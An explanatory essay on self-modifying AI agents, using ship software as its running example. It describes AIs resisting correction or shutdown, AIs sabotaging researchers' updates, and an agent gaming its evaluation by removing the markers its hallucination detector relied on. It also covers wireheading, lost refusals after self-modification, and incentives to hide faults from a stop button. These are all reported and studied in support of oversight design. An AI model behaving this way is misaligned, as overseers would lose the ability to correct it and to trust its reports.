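The agent acts in steps. At each step it takes an action, receives a percept (its sensor input) and adds both to its history. Its policy is the rule for choosing the next action from the history, and its belief gives the probability of each possible percept. The utility function *u* assigns a score between 0 and 1 to every step. A discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less, so the total is the first score plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on. The total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ).

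Everitt and colleagues model self-modification by splitting every action into two parts. One part affects the world, and the other determines what the agent will be at the next step. In their policy model, the second part selects the next policy, as if an engine controller could swap its control program while running. In their utility model, it selects the next utility function, and the agent then follows the best policy for that function. An agent can stay unchanged by selecting its current policy or utility function.

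Both models deliberately exaggerate the agent's power by letting it make essentially any modification at any step. If an agent would not misuse unlimited access, it would not misuse more limited access either.

In these models, self-modification includes accidental changes as well as deliberate ones. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has modified itself, because it will act differently afterwards. Ordinary machine learning does not count, however. Q-learning, a standard method, adjusts its estimates of how good each action is as rewards come in, but the models treat it as one fixed policy because the rule leading from history to action never changes. The results below therefore do not show that a collision-avoidance model that keeps learning at sea is safe.

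### Three ways to value a change

An agent deciding whether to modify itself has to estimate how well things will go afterwards. The estimate depends on whether the agent scores the future with its current utility function or the one it will have after the modification, and on which policy it expects to follow. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent by how they settle these two points.

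In the formulas, *t* is the step at which the agent is deciding, and *k* is the step it is evaluating, either *t* or a later step. *Q* is the value of an action at step *k*, *h*′ is the history after adding that action and the next percept, E is the average over possible percepts, and *V* is the value of everything that follows. The policy being assessed is π, and πₖ₊₁ is the policy the action installs.

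- Hedonistic: *Q* = E[*u*ₖ₊₁(*h*′) + γ*V*(*h*′, π)]
- Ignorant: *Q* = E[*u*ₜ(*h*′) + γ*V*(*h*′, π)]
- Realistic: *Q* = E[*u*ₜ(*h*′) + γ*V*(*h*′, πₖ₊₁)]

The hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have after that step's action. The other two agents score every step with their current utility function. Only the realistic formula has the newly installed policy choose later actions.

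In an invented example, an agent controls the cooling of a ship's main engine. It scores 1 for each watch (a duty period, usually four hours) in which the temperature stays in range, and 0 otherwise. It succeeds in 80% of watches. The agent can also edit the file that holds its scoring rule, so it could replace the rule with one that always returns 1. If it did, nothing would reward it for cooling the engine, and the temperature would stay in range in only 30% of watches.

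| Agent | Expected score per watch if it keeps the rule | Expected score per watch if it rewrites the rule | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 | 1 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 0.8 | 0.8 | Has no preference |
| Realistic | 0.8 | 0.3 | Keeps the rule |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals over all later watches are ten times these figures, so the choices stay the same.

The hedonistic agent rewrites its scoring rule because the new rule will give a score of 1 at any temperature. Everitt and colleagues prove that no other policy can do better by this agent's measure, since a constant score of 1 adds up to the maximum discounted total, 1/(1 − γ). The result also holds if the agent correctly predicts its own later behaviour, because an overheated engine would still score 1 under the new rule.

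Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug lets it submit a command that sets its utility function to 1, and it then only has to make sure that nobody changes the function back. In the worst case, such an agent cares only about its own survival and is hard to stop. It might instead be indifferent to being shut down, and the proof does not show which to expect.

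The ignorant agent uses the right rule to judge the future but wrongly assumes that its present control program will still be running, so it expects 0.8 whether or not it rewrites the rule. It therefore has no motive to rewrite the rule or to avoid doing so. If storage were nearly full, it might delete the scoring file to free some space. Designers typically get an ignorant agent when they treat the software as separate from the world it acts on. Of the three agents, this is probably the closest to ordinary shipboard software, since a program that tidies a disk seldom models itself as files on that disk.

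The realistic agent predicts that the new rule would make it stop attending to cooling. It scores that future by its current rule, so it keeps that rule. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that if a realistic agent's first policy is the best available, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent has chosen well so far and considers installing a program that would act worse than its current one after at least one possible sensor reading. Because the agent believes every reading has some chance of occurring, installing the program has a lower expected score than keeping the current one. An agent that always picks the highest expected score will therefore reject the program, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

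Everitt and colleagues (2016) conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. Orseau and Ring (2011) and Hibbard (2012) had already discussed equivalent value functions. Hibbard proved that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself, whereas the 2016 theorem covers all optimal policies, including those that break ties at random.

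Even if its self-modifications are harmless in the theorem's sense, a realistic agent may replace its program with one that scores equally well, such as a faster version of the same routine. A shipboard AI that did this would be running software that no surveyor had seen.

### What the theorem leaves out

Everitt and colleagues measure harm by the original utility function and assume that it captures what the designers want. If it doesn't, the realistic agent protects the error. Suppose the engine's manufacturer finds that the permitted temperature range is too high and asks for a lower one. An agent with the new range would keep the engine within the old range during perhaps 50% of watches, so accepting the correction is worth 0.5 per watch under the agent's present rule, while refusing it is worth 0.8. The agent therefore has a reason to resist the chief engineer as well as a reason not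 to tamper with its own rule.

The same preference can undermine useful parts of a design. Some agents are meant to learn their utility function from people. If the function changes as the agent learns, a realistic agent will prefer to modify itself so that it stops learning. Designers also make agents occasionally try unfamiliar actions, in case the agents' picture of the world is wrong. This exploration usually lowers the expected score, so a realistic agent may remove it.

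Another gap is tampering with percepts (sensor inputs), which Everitt and colleagues say their result does not cover. If the engine agent's score depends on the thermometer reading, it could alter the calibration so that every reading fell within range, and score 1 per watch instead of 0.8 without changing its utility function. Omohundro describes a similar weakness in a chess robot whose utility function is the number in its win counter, which the robot can increase without winning. He thought that a function defined by real events would avoid the problem. For an engine, the designer would have to define the score by the actual temperature, which the software can measure only through sensors.

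The theorem also covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to. A later version of the program may act badly in other situations, which makes no difference if nobody intervenes. But if an officer takes manual control and then hands it back, the engine may be in a state that the agent would never have produced, and nothing guarantees that the later version will act well there.

Finally, the agent has to know which of its actions modify it. Everitt and colleagues assumed that it does and called for later work to relax this assumption. A voyage-planning assistant that edits a shared configuration file may not know that its own limits are stored there. Under their definitions, such an assistant is "ignorant", even if its designers chose its objective well.

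### Agents that make small mistakes

Everitt's realistic agent always chooses the best available action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) used the same model but made the agent slightly imperfect. For each of four imperfections, they calculated the largest possible gap between the score the agent could still earn and the score it would actually get.

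The table gives their formulas, with examples for an agent whose discount factor is 0.9. The agent's maximum total score is 10, except in the last row, where the correct discount factor is 0.99 and the maximum is 100.

| Imperfection | Greatest possible loss | Example | Can self-modification make it grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's choices are up to ε worse than the best | ε/γ^(*t*−1), up to 1/(1 − γ) | With ε = 0.1, 0.1 at the first watch and 10 by the 45th | Yes |
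| Its score is wrong by up to ε at each step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | With ε = 0.01, 0.2 | No |
| The probabilities it predicts are wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | With ε = 0.01, about 1.65 | No |
| It discounts the future too heavily | Depends on both discount factors | About 87 out of 100 | No |

Only errors of choice can compound, because the agent discounts future losses. When it decides at watch 1, a loss at watch *t* counts for only γ^(*t*−1) of its size. Suppose a rewrite would leave the engine agent working normally for now but useless from the 45th watch, about a week later. The total loss is 10 when measured from that watch, but at watch 1 it counts as only 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097. An agent whose choices can be up to 0.1 worse than the best may therefore accept the rewrite. If it couldn't modify itself, its errors would stay at or below 0.1.

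Discounting less heavily delays the damage but doesn't prevent it. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an error still 1% of the maximum, total failure could come after 460 watches, or about eleven weeks.

The other imperfections don't compound, because the agent still chooses perfectly by its own standards and sees no advantage in a version that would choose differently. They can still lead to much worse outcomes. Whether or not it can modify itself, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 prefers seven good watches followed by permanent failure to seven bad watches followed by permanent success, because it values the first at 5.2 and the second at 4.8. With the correct factor of 0.99, the values would be 6.8 and 93.2.

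These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues stress that an imperfect agent need not decline this far, and they assume that nobody outside the agent can correct it, whereas a ship has engineers. They also give every error a fixed maximum size, while real software may be usually accurate but occasionally badly wrong. Even so, their result makes the 2016 theorem much less reassuring, because all practical planning software makes some errors of choice. Even if an engine agent tests within 1% of the best possible performance in January, that score puts no useful limit on how badly the version it selects for itself in February could perform.

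### Changes that make later correction less effective

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, ask whether people could still teach a self-modifying agent a better goal, rather than whether it would still pursue its original one. They call an agent "teachable" if it can still take in corrections, new limits and new goals after any series of modifications that its controls permit. An agent might lose this ability and still perform its usual work well.

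In theory, an agent that could modify itself might lose its ability to learn. It might simplify its internal picture of the world and lose distinctions that its score rarely rewards. For example, a detector that no longer separated small wooden boats from waves would treat later pictures of such boats as noise. The agent might also change how strongly it responds to corrections, or change the rule by which it accepts further changes and start rejecting any that would restore its ability to learn.

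Suppose an engine agent treats 90 °C as the upper limit for a bearing, and an engineer repeatedly tells it that the limit should be 80 °C. If each correction closes half the remaining gap, four corrections bring the agent's limit down to 80.6 °C. If the agent has modified itself to give corrections less weight, so that each closes only 1% of the remaining gap, four corrections bring it down only to 89.6 °C. The two versions look identical to the crew as long as the bearing stays below 80 °C.

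Wang and colleagues suggest that agents may have an incentive to make such changes, since corrections can reduce the score they expect. Everitt's realistic agent, which would rather stop learning a new utility function, is an example. An agent could also become hard to correct without trying to resist correction, if it reduced the weight of corrections to make its everyday learning steadier.

The empirical support is thin. In a small synthetic test, Wang and colleagues trained one model up to a fixed limit and let another continue past it. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 0.917 and 0.915. After both models received the same limited correction, performance on related held-back examples improved by 0.0050 for the first and 0.0044 for the second. The reported margins were 0.0039 and 0.0033, so the difference is small by comparison. The second model was also only trained for longer, and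 neither edited itself. Wang and colleagues call the test a toy illustration and rely on reasoning to make their case.

Wang and colleagues accept that firm limits on what a system may do are often the best immediate defence, but point out that these limits do not preserve its ability to learn. They want a check on every self-edit that rejects any edit that would make the agent too hard to correct. This check has to lie outside anything the agent can edit.

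They also accept that controlling behaviour is a sound strategy for fixed systems. A frozen model on a ship doesn't learn at sea, so it has no learning ability to lose, and its supplier can retrain a copy ashore. Their warning therefore applies mainly to owners who want a model to keep learning in service.

### Would a capable agent avoid improving itself?

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, draws a more hopeful conclusion from goal preservation. Many accounts of catastrophic risk assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so. Salib, a law professor, argues that a more capable successor would threaten the original AI for the same reasons that people worry about highly capable AI. The successor might pursue different goals and be better at achieving them.

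Copying the goal into the successor does not necessarily solve this. If the original earns credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, a successor with a copy of that rule earns credit only for its own, and the two compete for metal. Sharing a single scoring rule may not help either, because training often produces goals that only resemble the rule. The original might have learned to value bending metal into clips, while the successor discovers casting and learns to value that. The successor is then a failure by the original's standards, even if it makes more clips.

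Salib supports this with an experiment in which an AI learned to open locked chests with keys. Keys were always scarce in training, so collecting all of them was a good strategy. When the experimenters supplied twice as many keys as chests, the AI kept collecting keys it could not use.

His prediction depends on the order in which three abilities appear. He expects AI systems to recognise the danger of a successor with other goals before they can improve themselves, and to be able to improve themselves before they can reliably give a successor their own goals. An AI at roughly human level would therefore hold back from improving itself until it could reliably pass on its goals. The supporting evidence is dated, as it includes a judgement that GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, was not yet very good at machine-learning research.

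In the engine example, whether the agent would gain by retraining itself depends on the probability *p* that its goal would survive. The temperature would stay in range in 95% of watches if the new version kept the goal, and in 30% if it did not. The expected share of watches in range after retraining is therefore 0.95*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), which exceeds the present 0.8 when *p* is above about 77%. Salib's agent does not retrain itself because it puts *p* below that figure.

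An agent that put *p* at 90% would expect an average result of 0.885 and go ahead. If the true probability were only 50%, the average result would be 0.625, worse than before. A capable agent with a sound motive for caution can therefore still harm the engine by being overconfident. Even if 90% were correct, the agent would be accepting a one-in-ten chance of losing proper control of the cooling, which few engineers would approve.

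Salib's argument also covers only deliberate research that makes an AI more capable, carried out by a system that understands that it has goals and that a successor might not share them. He excludes improvement by fluke. He also notes that people might improve AI using narrow tools that lack this awareness, which he considers a serious danger.

Most changes that could endanger a ship fall outside that sense. A learning routine that starts to ignore weak radar echoes does not reason about its successor. A language-model assistant needs only permission to write a file to save a note telling itself to disregard an alarm in heavy rain. Neither has to understand machine learning, so there is no reason to expect either to recognize the danger before it changes. Salib's argument concerns what a capable agent would want, so it doesn't rule out changes that an agent makes by accident or without understanding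 them.

Salib points out that AI systems would also have reason to stop people from building better models, because people tend to stop running obsolete ones. He suggests that the systems might corrupt researchers' data or add bugs to their code. On a ship, an agent that was reluctant to rewrite itself could obstruct the supplier's next update for the same reason.

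## What self-modifying AI agents have done in experiments

Since 2024, researchers have built agents that change their own code, stored notes, tools or parameters. The four studies below used language models on computing tasks such as repairing software, and none involved a ship. Their results are evidence of how an agent's performance and safety change once it starts modifying itself. They cannot be used to test Salib's prediction that a capable agent would avoid changing itself, because the researchers in each study set the agents up to do so.

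### Testing changes instead of proving them

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are infeasible for practical software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The agent changes its own program, and a set of programming tasks measures whether the new version does better.

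The agent consists of a language model and a surrounding Python program, which contains its instructions, tools and workflow. It can edit any part of that program, but not the language model, the tasks, or the procedure that chooses which versions to build on. It started with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files.

Each run has 80 rounds, and each round produces one new agent. The fixed procedure picks an existing agent as the parent. A separate language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one improvement, which the parent then writes into a copy of its own program. The new agent attempts 10 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in Python projects. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt another 140. No person approves the changes, although the researchers monitor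 them.

Every agent that can still edit code joins an archive of possible parents, even if it scores worse than its own parent. An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and already has *n* working offspring is chosen as a parent with probability proportional to 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*). An agent that solves 50% of tasks but has nine offspring gets a weight of 0.05, about the same as one that solves 20% and has none. Weak versions can therefore still become parents, and some prove useful later. The best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored below their own parents.

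Zhang and colleagues compared the full method with three restricted forms of it. Polyglot, the other benchmark, has tasks in several programming languages.

| Method | SWE-bench tasks solved | Polyglot tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
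| Only the latest working agent survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The gains are real, but the scores used to select an agent overstate them. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used for selection but only 30.7% of the full benchmark, where the starting agent solved 14.2%. Its improvement over the starting agent was 24 percentage points on the selection tasks and 16.5 on the full benchmark. Some shrinkage is expected when a method picks the highest of many noisy scores. The same would happen with a ship's software if a supplier chose a version by its results on a small set of recorded encounters.

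The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Zhang and colleagues ran the cheaper Polyglot experiment three times. The mean score was 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the result was not luck. The language models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the absolute scores are outdated, but the comparison between methods is not.

Most of the improvements were ordinary engineering changes that let the agent view selected lines of a file, replace one piece of text at a time, and make several attempts before choosing the best. The SWE-bench agent kept its advantage with a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solving 59.5% of tasks compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. But the Polyglot agent, which was scored using o3-mini, beat the starting agent by only about one point when the researchers substituted either of two other models. A supplier that replaced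 the language model in such a system could lose most of the benefit of the agent's earlier changes.

In the SWE-bench run, only 41 of the 80 new agents (51.3%) could still edit code at a basic level. The other 39 had lost this ability, which the method depends on, and the procedure discarded them.

### A perfect score from a disabled check

Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on a reliability problem. The language model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text, without using the tool, when its input became very long. In one example, it wrote that six software tests had passed, although it had run none of them. A maintenance assistant with the same fault could report a pump test that never took place.

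To detect this, the researchers made the agent's program add markers to the log whenever it actually used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent earned up to 1 point on a task for avoiding imitation, and up to 2 if the model also used tools every time it ran. The final score was the average over three tasks.

In a run of 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2.0 by honest means. Its lineage had improved the log and then tried methods such as deleting invented tool results from the text. Another agent scored the full 2.0 after only two changes. It had stopped writing the markers that the detector looked for, although it had been instructed to leave them alone. The detector therefore found nothing, but the false reports remained a problem.

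The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agent, which cheated this way more often when the code was visible. The agent could still cheat with the code hidden because the detector relied on markers that the agent's own program wrote. A ship's monitor would have the same weakness if it judged a collision-avoidance system by the confidence values that system logs. The case also resembles tampering with sensor inputs, which Everitt's theorem on goal preservation does not cover.

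A comment in the new code described the edit as a switch from text markers to a structured format, and a hurried reviewer could have taken it for harmless tidying. The experiment does not establish that the agent was trying to deceive anyone. A procedure that favours high scores will favour a change like this however the change came about.

Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate the rest and halt it. This is similar to an independent monitor, but the marker case shows that the agent must also be unable to rewrite the evidence the monitor uses.

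### Editing the improvement procedure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that turns a failure into a proposed improvement, and the agent could not change it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues made that step editable in *Hyperagents* (2026). Jenny Zhang was a lead author of both studies. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that can change the whole program, including its own code.

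A hyperagent could edit its prompts, tools, memory, logging, error handling and the number of times it called the language model. The researchers fixed the model, the tasks, the evaluator, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. They did this for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep the runs comparable.

The figures here are medians from five runs of each method. In one task the agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. Its accuracy on papers held back for the final test rose from 0 to 0.710. The first agent scored 0 only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so a fairer comparison is with an existing hand-written reviewer program, which scored 0.630. On Polyglot the share of tasks solved rose from 0.084 to 0.267, about as much as with the earlier system.

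Making the improvement procedure editable helped in one comparison but not clearly in another. When the researchers held the first meta agent fixed, the median on paper review stayed at 0, significantly worse than the full method. But when people adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed procedure to the task by hand, it reached 0.590, which was not significantly different from the full method's 0.710. The experiment supports the claim that a hyperagent can replace some human engineering, but leaves open whether it can do better. In a separate trial, the agents could also edit the rule for choosing parents. They averaged 0.491 across two tasks, against 0.532 with the researchers' fixed rule. This difference was not significant either, so keeping the rule out of the agents' reach did not measurably hurt their performance.

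The meta agents did learn methods that carried over to a new task. Zhang and colleagues took meta agents that had developed on paper review and robotics and had them improve a new task agent for grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 rounds, the median gain in accuracy was 0.620, compared with 0 for the original meta agent. The experienced meta agents had added performance records and a lasting memory to their programs without being told to. A shipboard system with the same freedom could add a memory that its approval documents don't mention, and its later decisions would depend on that memory.

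One of these memories records an overcorrection. A version of the paper reviewer had reached 61% accuracy, but two versions later it was accepting 94% of papers and its accuracy had fallen to 52%. The meta agent was able to identify the cause and revise the instructions because it could compare the reviewer's decisions with the conferences' real ones. A lookout system that overcorrected for false alarms would have no correct answers to check against while under way, and might stay in its worse state for much longer.

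The researchers ran all the code in isolated containers without general internet access, limited its time, memory and computing power, and logged every change. To protect the final test, they hid its tasks from the agents, but they note that this doesn't stop an agent from gaming the scores it trains on. They also warn that self-modifying systems may eventually change faster than people can audit them.

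### An earlier agent that changed while running

In *Gödel Agent*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) built an agent that could rewrite its own improvement routine. The agent replaced parts of its program in the computer's working memory rather than creating a new copy to test, and the new logic took effect in the next round. The underlying language model stayed fixed. There was no archive and no outside rule for choosing versions, so the agent used its latest score to decide whether to revise its program again, return to an earlier method or stop.

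The researchers ran six cycles on each of four benchmarks, with at most 30 rounds per cycle. The agent scored 64.2% on math problems in several languages, compared with 28.0% for the standard method of asking the model to reason step by step. The gain on graduate-level science questions was much smaller, from 29.2% to 34.9%.

Without restrictions, the agent scored 90.6% on the mathematics problems. Yin and colleagues attribute such gains mainly to the agent asking more powerful models, such as GPT-4o, for help. This was legitimate in their experiment but could be dangerous on a ship, because a system that passed its difficult decisions to a server ashore would do well in trials and fail when the satellite link dropped.

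In 100 trials of self-modification on the mathematics problems, the agent's performance dropped temporarily in 92% and ended worse than the original program's in 14%. In 4%, the agent stopped unexpectedly, typically because it had damaged its own improvement routine. With 100 trials, the true rate of ending worse could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 22%.

These rates come from GPT-3.5, an old and weak model by current standards, and a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes. The temporary drops are still instructive because an agent that changes its program while using it has to work with each bad version until it finds a better one. On a ship's navigation system, that could take an entire watch.

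### Unintended losses of safety

Zhang's team found no harmful behaviour in the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced, but programming tasks are a poor way to look for it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues measured safety directly in agents that changed themselves in four ways. They call a change "misevolution" when it leads to unintended and harmful results.

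| Route | What the agent changed | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Its parameters, by training on tasks it had generated | Safety scores fell in every model tested |
| Memory | Its stored strategies, with the parameters fixed | Refusals of requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the success rate of such requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6% |
| Tools | The tools it wrote or took from the internet | Agents created and reused tools with possible weaknesses in over 76% of cases, and failed to reject malicious outside tools about 93% of the time |
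| Workflow | The arrangement of steps in its work | Misevolution occurred here as well |

Nobody in these experiments was trying to make the agents less safe. In the model experiments, the agents practised skills such as coding or using a computer. Shao and colleagues measured the safety of two models every ten steps during 200 steps of training and found a gradual decline. After training, one computer-using agent carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on fraudulent websites it had previously avoided.

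The memory result is more troubling for ships because the model's parameters never changed. A coding agent worked through SWE-bench three times and summarised useful strategies from its own attempts. With those summaries in its input, it refused far fewer harmful requests. An owner could truthfully say that a shipboard assistant uses a frozen model even while its saved notes change how it behaves.

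Another experiment tested whether past success could teach an agent a bad habit. Researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and the feedback on them, and gave them to seven leading models. In more than 60% of cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action that had earned good feedback before, even though it went against the interests of the user or the business. In one medical case, the agent offered reassurance and breathing exercises to someone who had been shot. On a ship, a voyage-planning assistant whose records contained praise for early arrivals might similarly propose a fast route into bad weather.

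Because people wrote those histories, the 60% figure shows how strongly a misleading record can influence an agent, but it is weak evidence of how often agents build up such records themselves. Shao and colleagues obtained similar results when they simulated the conversations in full, but on a smaller scale. Refusing to write malicious code is also very different from keeping a lookout. The part most likely to apply at sea is the mechanism, in which an agent improves at the task it practises and loses a behaviour the practice neither requires nor measures.

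### From the sandbox to a ship

The gains in the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents* came from trying many versions in isolation and scoring them against known answers. Owners have good reason to want such gains, and a supplier could use the same method ashore with a simulator and recorded traffic, then submit the best version for approval as an ordinary update. Ships do meet conditions missing from the supplier's recordings, as supporters of learning in service could point out, but they can send new recordings ashore, where people can also establish what the right answers were.

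Isolation also limited the harm when agents failed. The 39 agents that could no longer edit code only wasted some computing time. If a collision-avoidance program lost a basic ability in the Singapore Strait, the crew would have only minutes to notice and take over. A coding benchmark doesn't test that handover, or how a ship behaves in a current while its software restarts.

The closest thing to a physical machine in these studies is a simulated four-legged robot in *Hyperagents*. The agents wrote rules for scoring the robot's movements, and a separate learning program used those rules to train the robot's controller. The agents practised by writing rules for walking forward, then had to write one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. Their median score on this test rose from 0.060 to 0.372. The robot usually learned to jump, whereas with other methods it often just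 stood tall. But the controller did not rewrite itself while the robot was moving, and a fall did no damage. An aircraft with adaptive flight control is physically more like a ship, but its software adjusts the controller's settings without rewriting the program.

Cheating on a measure, by contrast, can also happen outside sandboxes and programming tasks. Orca AI's trial counted close encounters per 1,000 nautical miles, which is a sensible measure if the system being judged cannot alter the count. If a system were optimising that figure and could also edit the detector that supplies it, an edit that made the detector miss small craft would improve the system's score. The figure also wouldn't show the loss of another ability, such as recognising a distress signal, so someone would have to test for that separately after every change.

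## Why a fixed block and not the AI's own judgement

Suppose a collision-avoidance system has raised false warnings in three storms and works out that it could prevent them by raising its detection threshold to ignore weaker radar echoes. A supplier that foresees this can store the threshold where the system cannot write to it, train the system to leave it alone, or let the system change it whenever the system judges the change safe.

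Only the protected storage is a hard block, since training and self-assessment are soft restrictions. Training fails if the system did not fully learn the intended disposition, or if something later weakens it, as saved notes did in the experiments by Shao and colleagues. Self-assessment fails when the assessment is wrong. A hard block fails if the designers missed a way around it, and even when it works, it stops good changes as well as bad ones.

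That last drawback makes self-assessment appealing. The onboard system has the newest data about its surroundings and could correct a fault within hours of noticing it, while a supplier might take weeks.

### A system that checks its own changes

The main argument against self-assessment is that the fault that makes a change bad may also affect the system's assessment of it. Suppose the detector mistakes small wooden boats for rain clutter. To test the new threshold, the system replays its recordings of the three storms, in which it has already labelled the boats as noise. The replay shows fewer false warnings and no missed vessels, so the system reports high confidence in the change, even though someone who looked at the camera pictures would find the boats.

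The system's high confidence in a change is evidence for that change only if the system would have been less confident in a bad one. Here it would have been just as confident, so the people responsible for the ship should give its report little weight.

Some faults affect a system's proposal but not its check of that proposal. A system with accurate vision might propose a clumsy steering routine and then discover the problem in a simulator. How often the proposal and the check share a fault is an empirical question, and nobody seems to have measured this for ships. It would be optimistic, however, to assume that the two fail independently. Butler and Finelli found that even separately written programs could not be shown to fail independently, and a system that checks itself uses the same sensors, training data and parameters for both the proposal and the check.

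### How much a shared fault matters

An invented calculation gives a sense of scale. One proposed change in 100 is dangerous. The system's check accepts 95% of good changes and 10% of dangerous ones. If a good change gains *g* on average and a dangerous one costs *L*, letting the system decide is worth, per proposal:

0.99 × 0.95 × *g* − 0.01 × 0.10 × *L* = 0.9405*g* − 0.001*L*

Refusing every change is worth zero, so refusal is better when *L* is more than about 940 times *g*. If shared faults lead the check to accept 50% of dangerous changes, the last term becomes 0.005*L* and the threshold falls to about 190 times *g*.

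These thresholds are also the odds that an accepted change is good. Before any check, the odds are 99 to 1. Passing the check raises them to about 940 to 1, or to only about 190 to 1 if faults are shared. A check that accepted dangerous changes at the same rate as good ones would leave the odds unchanged.

A ship could easily fall between the two thresholds. Suppose a good change saves $1,000 over its useful life, and a dangerous one has a 5% chance of causing a $10 million collision, for an expected cost of $500,000. That cost is 500 times the saving, so letting the system decide saves money if its faults are independent but loses money if they are shared.

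A ship's system with a hard block can still be changed. It can send its proposal to people, so a refusal on board only delays the change. If a good change stays useful for 300 days and approval takes 30, the delay loses a tenth of the benefit. The table assumes that reviewers accept 95% of good changes, the same share as the system, but only 5% of dangerous ones, because they can look at the pictures and run their own tests.

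| Who decides | Dangerous changes accepted | Net result per 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because the ship refuses every change | 0% | $0 |
| The system, with independent faults | 10% | About +$44,000 |
| The system, with shared faults | 50% | About −$156,000 |
| People, after 30 days | 5% | About +$60,000 |

The result for human review depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers accept 5% of dangerous changes. Review beats refusing everything as long as they accept fewer than about 17%. But reviewers who only read the system's own report would repeat its mistakes. If they accepted 50% of dangerous changes, the result would be about −$165,000, which is worse than leaving the decision to the system because the ship would also have paid for the delay.

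The table also leaves out the reviewers' time, which at $600 per proposal would cost slightly more than the whole gain. That is a good reason to group small changes into occasional updates. The system's own check is still useful for discarding poor proposals before anyone reviews them.

### Unwillingness as an alternative to a barrier

A fixed block has to close every route to self-modification the system might find. Everitt and colleagues expected this to be hard with highly intelligent agents and argued that getting an agent not to want to modify itself "should yield the more robust solution". An unwilling agent does not look for gaps, so a gap the designers missed does less harm. Unwillingness also leaves room for useful changes, so they saw no need for a utility function that punishes every self-modification. This flexibility is less of an advantage on a ship, where even a harmless rewrite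 would be unapproved.

Their preference makes sense for the realistic agent in their theorem, but a supplier cannot inspect a trained model and confirm that it is one. Testing can show that the model left its files alone in the situations the testers thought of, but it may later face one they didn't think of. In 2026 the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases of models going beyond what people had authorised.

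A fixed block is easier to examine than the AI's judgement. Engineers can list the accounts and programs that have write access, attempt the forbidden write from each, and repeat the test after every update. They may overlook a way around the block, but they are searching a design that people wrote and can read.

An owner can rely on both a fixed block and the AI's own judgement. Suppose a system attempts to change itself at one opportunity in 1,000, and one attempt in 100 gets past the block. The system would then change itself at one opportunity in 100,000. This calculation holds only if the attempts are more or less accidental, since a system that searched for gaps would succeed more often. A good disposition therefore makes the block more effective. The block also protects that disposition by preventing the system from rewriting the parameters and stored instructions that produce it.

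### Corrigibility

However, an AI that is unwilling to change may also resist the chief engineer's corrections. An owner needs a system that doesn't modify itself but lets authorised people modify it.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues named this property in *Corrigibility* (2015). A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports them, and it preserves people's ability to correct it when it creates other agents or modifies itself. A ship's navigation system behind a hard block could not repair the block itself, but it could still report that a protected file had become writable.

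Writing a scoring rule that produces this behaviour is difficult even for a stop button. For example, a voyage-planning agent might score 10 for a normal voyage and *c* for stopping when the master presses the button, which has a 20% chance of happening. By hiding a fault, the agent could lower that chance to 5%, but its score for a normal voyage would drop to 9.5. Its expected score is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2*c* if it is honest and 0.95 × 9.5 + 0.05*c* if it hides the fault, so it gains by hiding the fault whenever *c* is below about 6.8. But if *c* is too high, the agent gains by getting itself stopped. If it could raise the chance of a press to 80% by behaving alarmingly, with the same 0.5 drop in its score for a normal voyage, it would do so whenever *c* was above about 10.2.

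As manipulation gets easier, the safe range shrinks towards a single value, 10. That value would also have to change whenever the voyage's prospects changed.

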